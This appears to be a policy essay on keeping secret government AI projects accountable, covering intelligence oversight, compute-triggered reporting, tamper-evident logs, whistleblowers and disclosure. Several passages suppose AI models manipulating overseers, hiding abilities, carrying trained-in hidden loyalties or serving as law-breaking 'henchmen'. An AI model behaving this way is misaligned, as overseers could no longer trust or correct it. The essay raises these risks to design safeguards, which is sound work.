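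The secret surveillance court sees the government's applications for surveillance, but those applications need not describe the AI that will read the results. In ordinary courts, the government can claim that a case would expose state secrets, and judges often dismiss the case.

Two bills for 2027 would help a little. The House intelligence committee's version would forbid agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. A secret project on the scale of a frontier training run would cost billions of dollars, so it might be easiest to find in the accounts. The House bill would also pay for more access to frontier models. JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* reports that the Senate committee voted 14–3 for a version that expands oversight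 of the agencies' AI.

Britain gives judges a larger role. A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve warrants for interception, hacking and keeping large sets of personal data. If an agency trained a model on such data, a judge would probably learn what data it used, but no warrant covers the model itself. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for data that people do not expect to be private, after the agencies complained that the old rules made it hard to train AI.

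British citizens can also complain to a special tribunal without first proving that anyone spied on them. In 2015 it ruled that GCHQ's access to data collected by the NSA had been unlawful because the safeguards were secret. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar challenge for lack of proof. But the British claimants brought their case only after Edward Snowden's leak revealed the data sharing.

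The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than its American counterparts. Ministers can withhold information from it, the prime minister can remove passages from its reports, and it generally cannot examine operations still under way. Its report on Russia reached the prime minister in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020, and a similar nine-month delay could last longer than an AI project's lead over its rivals.

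### Controls inside the project

A laboratory's technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous capability. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require them to report to the project's leaders every three months, whenever effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The compute trigger is useful because it works even if nobody recognises the danger. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If a project doubled its effective compute every four months, using these thresholds for reporting would produce a report every four, eight and roughly ten months respectively (4 × log₂ 6 ≈ 10.3).

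For emergencies, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, a system that American officials have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a duty officer. The project would keep this officer away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt to auditors, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. A saboteur could abuse this power, but could not stop the work for long without convincing others.

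The board with binding powers would vote before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems. A proposal would need more than a simple majority to pass. The nearest American precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, at most three of them from one party. However, that board can only make recommendations, which the energy department must answer but may reject.

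These controls mainly address loss of control over the AI. *Safety Features* does not cover concentration of power and would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible. The board could therefore correctly approve a safe, obedient model that a president then used against his opponents.

Congress also cannot create a board for a project it has never heard of, and a president who set one up by order could dissolve it the same way. It would be better for Congress to establish the board by law in advance, with authority over any federal training run above a certain size. An agency that hid such a run from the board would then be breaking the law from the first day.

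### More than one holder

Exclusive access to advanced AI is one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. An agency would gain less from a secret model if other parts of the state had the same one. A law could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to give equal access, on the same day, to a second agency, the inspector general, technical staff working for Congress and a few companies that defend important networks. The second agency could check claims about the model's abilities, and legislators could use the model to search thousands of pages of classified accounts.

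If more institutions held copies of the model's weights, there would also be more places to steal them from, so it would be safer to keep one copy in a secure data centre and let the other institutions send it questions. But whoever ran the data centre could then read the overseers' questions, and CIA staff have already searched computers that Senate investigators were using. The overseers would need their own section of the data centre, run by people the agency could not dismiss.

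Officials could easily defeat a sharing rule in a compartmented programme if they could decide who had a "need to know", so the law would have to name the recipients. Even then, all the recipients would depend on a single model, so sharing would not protect against a hidden loyalty that someone had trained into it.

### AI that refuses, and records of what it did

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, an idea they call Law-Following AI. They were particularly worried about governments that replaced officials with AI "henchmen", which would break the law whenever their superiors asked. A law-following system would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide.

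A model inside a secret programme would have only the information its operators gave it. In 2001 a single Justice Department lawyer wrote the opinions that supported the NSA's secret surveillance. A model given only those opinions might well have classified the programme as legal. One helpful rule would require the model to report any serious legal doubt to the inspector general as well as to its operator. Another would require two people from different bodies to approve any retraining that could stop the model refusing a task.

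The Pentagon might resist using models that refuse some requests. It blacklisted Anthropic over two restrictions on use, and it would probably see little difference between refusals based on a contract and those based on a statute. Congress could settle this by requiring the refusals itself. It would have to define them narrowly, since people could die if a model stopped working during an attack over an unclear point of law.

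Good records would let investigators reconstruct what people asked a model to do. An agency could alter an ordinary log afterwards, but there is a simple way to make changes visible. Software runs each entry, together with a short code from the entry before it, through a mathematical function that produces a new code:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), entry n)

If someone later changes entry 50, its code and every code after it change too. Each evening the agency could send the latest code to a court or to Congress's auditors. They would not need to see any secrets, because the code, only 32 bytes long with a common function, reveals nothing useful about the entries. Years later they could check that the log an investigator received matched the one that existed when the agency sent the code.

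This proves that nobody has edited the log, but not that the log is complete. An agency could run the model on a computer that records nothing. Auditors could look for missing work by counting the chips and metering their use. A cluster of 10,000 chips can run for 240,000 chip-hours a day. If meters show that the chips were busy for 220,000 of them and the log covers only 160,000, someone has to account for the other 60,000. This check would still miss a separate cluster that auditors didn't know about.

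### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators could test whether a model hides its abilities or favours particular people, and check whether the agency's reports are accurate. They would need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw, so an evaluator who found something embarrassing could lose access. American courts rarely review clearance decisions.

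JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, has advised the American government since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew its main contract, and another agency had to step in to keep it going. To keep the evaluators of a secret AI project from depending on an agency in this way, Congress could choose them, pay them for fixed terms and let them publish a statement each year on whether they had received everything they asked for. If they stopped publishing it, outsiders would at least know something was wrong.

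Whistleblowers are most useful when the formal reports are false. *Safety Features* suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. An employee could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. The paper also notes that the law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that such a danger would be hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. The law could instead require only a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

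These changes would not help most of the people in a position to report abuses in a secret state project. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and the contractor law excludes work for them. Staff at these agencies have separate protections, but they generally cannot enforce them in court.

Intelligence staff can legally report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head or the director of national intelligence then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an official used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director withheld it after the Justice Department argued that it was not an urgent concern under the law.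 The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general wrote to them on 9 September. Trump dismissed him the following April.

A complaint about AI might fail more easily, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy and a director could describe almost any worry about superintelligence that way. A short list of technical events that always count as urgent would remove that discretion.

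### Reporting a capability by a fixed day

Suppose that on day 0 an NSA team in a secret compartment finds that its model can do a month of its staff's AI research in a day. The table compares current US rules with a hypothetical milestone rule, under which certain test results trigger a deadline.

| Who learns of it | Present rules | Milestone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency director and president | No legal deadline | Day 1 |
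| Inspector general | After a complaint or an audit | Day 1 |
| Intelligence committees | No set number of days | Day 3, all members and cleared technical staff |
| Defence committees | Next annual report, due by 1 March, if the work is a special access programme | Day 3 |
| Surveillance court | Perhaps never | Before any use on citizens' data |
| Public | Normally after 25 years, with exceptions | Day 90, in a short notice |

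If day 0 fell on 2 March, the annual report could arrive 364 days later. If capability doubled every four months, the project would by then be about eight times as capable as when the team made its discovery, compared with only about 1.7 times on day 90. The defence secretary can also restrict the report to the senior members of each committee. Because the report describes programmes, it might not include a particular test result.

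An agency could avoid the milestone rule by not running the test. The compute trigger would partly solve this, because every large increase in compute would require a full set of tests. The rules could also require the director to sign a statement every three months, even when there was nothing to report. Outsiders could not tell whether a report of nothing was true, but a prosecutor could use a signed lie as evidence. The threat of prosecution would deter less than it should, since nobody charged James Clapper after his false answer to the Senate in 2013.

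Legislators would also need ways to act on what they are told. They can withhold money, and both houses have procedures for publishing classified information. The House committee used its procedure in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but the president had agreed to the release. Oversight would depend less on legislators' courage if funding stopped automatically on day 30 unless the committees voted to continue it.

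### Telling people without helping rivals

The government can disclose that a capability exists without disclosing how to reproduce it. Whether such a rule would help China, which is the usual objection, therefore depends on what the government discloses.

| Information | Who could have it | How much it helps a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A capability has passed a named threshold | Public | Shows that it is possible |
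| Which safeguards apply and who approved them | Public, in outline | Little |
| Detailed test results, total compute, budget | Committees and inspector general | Shows what to aim for and what it costs |
| Training methods | Cleared evaluators | A great deal |
| Weights | Nobody outside the secure site | Almost everything, given enough chips |

The notice in the first row could help a rival by showing that such a model is possible. After Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, no government had to wonder whether money spent on building one would be wasted. Suppose a rival would match the NSA's model 12 months after day 0, but a notice in month 3 cut the remaining nine months by a third. The rival would then match the model in month 9. The United States would lose three months of its lead, but its citizens would learn of the model at least nine months earlier than if they had waited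 for the rival to reveal its own. If the rival's spies already knew about the model, the notice would do little to shorten that lead.

Merely revealing that some capabilities exist would be dangerous, for instance if it pointed to a particular flaw in a widely used product. In those cases, a judge or the board could allow disclosure to be delayed by 90 days at a time, and the government could publish the number of delays in force. The companies' statements on encryption in December 2026 show that partial disclosure can work, although the rumours that preceded them suggest that disclosures should follow a known timetable.

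### How much AI research may the government classify?

Private researchers can end an agency's monopoly on a discovery by making it themselves and publishing it, so legal limits on classification are also a check on secret projects. Mark and Scher conclude that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech probably protects AI algorithms, but not weights. It protects academic research most strongly and may protect commercial research less.

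American lawyers call an order not to publish research a prior restraint. Courts presume that such an order is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The government would struggle to show this for a paper on a more efficient training method, which might contribute to a disaster years later or never. It would have a better case for blocking instructions for an attack that anyone could carry out the next day.

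The closest precedents for software come from encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written, because export law treated it as a munition. A federal judge agreed with him that the code was speech, but the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

Mark and Scher think a law requiring approval before a company released a model would survive a legal challenge more easily than one that classified research, if Congress passed it and developers could appeal. They want such powers to keep dangerous AI from spreading. They point to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A similar law for AI would make it much easier for one agency to keep a discovery to itself, because the agency could silence the next person who made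 the same discovery. Congress could reduce this risk by making every classification order expire after a year unless a court renewed it.

The Constitution gives much less protection to people inside a project. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Newspapers have stronger rights. In 1971 the court refused to stop them from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. So a reporter could probably publish a leak about a secret AI project, but the person who leaked it could go to prison.

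### Inspection between states

A treaty could make each country declare its large data centres and let foreign inspectors check what ran there. This would address the fear that a rival is secretly far ahead. *Safety Features* proposes that an American national laboratory develop the tools for these checks, including mechanisms built into the chips, and suggests Sandia, which already works on remote sensing. The team could work outside the AGI project with lower clearances, which would make it easier to cooperate with other governments.

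Inspections of AI chips could be scheduled like inspections of nuclear material, according to how quickly a state could use what it diverted. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice within about a month if 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium go missing, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. If a frontier training run takes 160,000 chips for 90 days, inspectors who counted chips every month would discover a diversion when the run was at most about a third complete. If the run could be done with 40,000 chips in a year, inspectors would have more time to discover the diversion, but fewer chips would be missing.

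Counting chips works only for the ones a government has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspected secret site at short notice, but in its first 25 years no member did so, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. A government could also hide a classified run inside a declared data centre and refuse to let foreigners see the records.

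Treaty inspection also informs other governments before it informs citizens. Nuclear inspectors keep most of what they learn confidential. An AI treaty could leave the Chinese government knowing more about an American project than most members of Congress do, unless the treaty required inspectors to publish their main findings.

### The White House Accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in its single page:

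- Monitoring of models during training and use, including for hacking and for chemical and biological threats
- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Theerms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

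The six companies' agreement is mainly meant to prevent a company's model from behaving badly, and outside audits should help with that if the companies keep their word. It places no duties on an agency that builds, buys or steals a model, and it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public about a new capability. If officials ran a secret project inside one of the six companies, they could refuse security clearances to the auditor and the board committee, while the company went on publishing clean reports about its commercial models. The agreement also wouldn't bind a seventh developer owned by the state, since that developer would not have signed it.

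The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would put many of the same principles into law. Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill covers companies' risk management, governance and outside evaluation. Unless the final text also applies to federal agencies, it would leave the same gap.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under his intelligence director, on 4 October, and its report is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Under its charter, the task force will reportedly consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report should also cover civil liberties and standards for advanced models. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including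 "model control and accountability", according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState.

That last subject could include the government's own models, but the rest of the charter, as reported, is about companies giving information to the executive branch. Under a notification law of this kind, intelligence agencies would learn more about the laboratories, but Congress would learn nothing more about the agencies. Because the task force reports to the White House, legislators may see only what the president chooses to release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

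The Justice Department has set up a task force to target misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals, individuals and companies, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). American agencies are not on that list. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges in AI cases, so political appointees could hear early about a case against a government official.

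The February report would do the most for accountability if it recommended that federal agencies follow the rules it proposes for companies and submit the required reports to the full intelligence committees by a fixed deadline. Congress could also write such a rule without waiting for the task force, since it controls funding for the chips.
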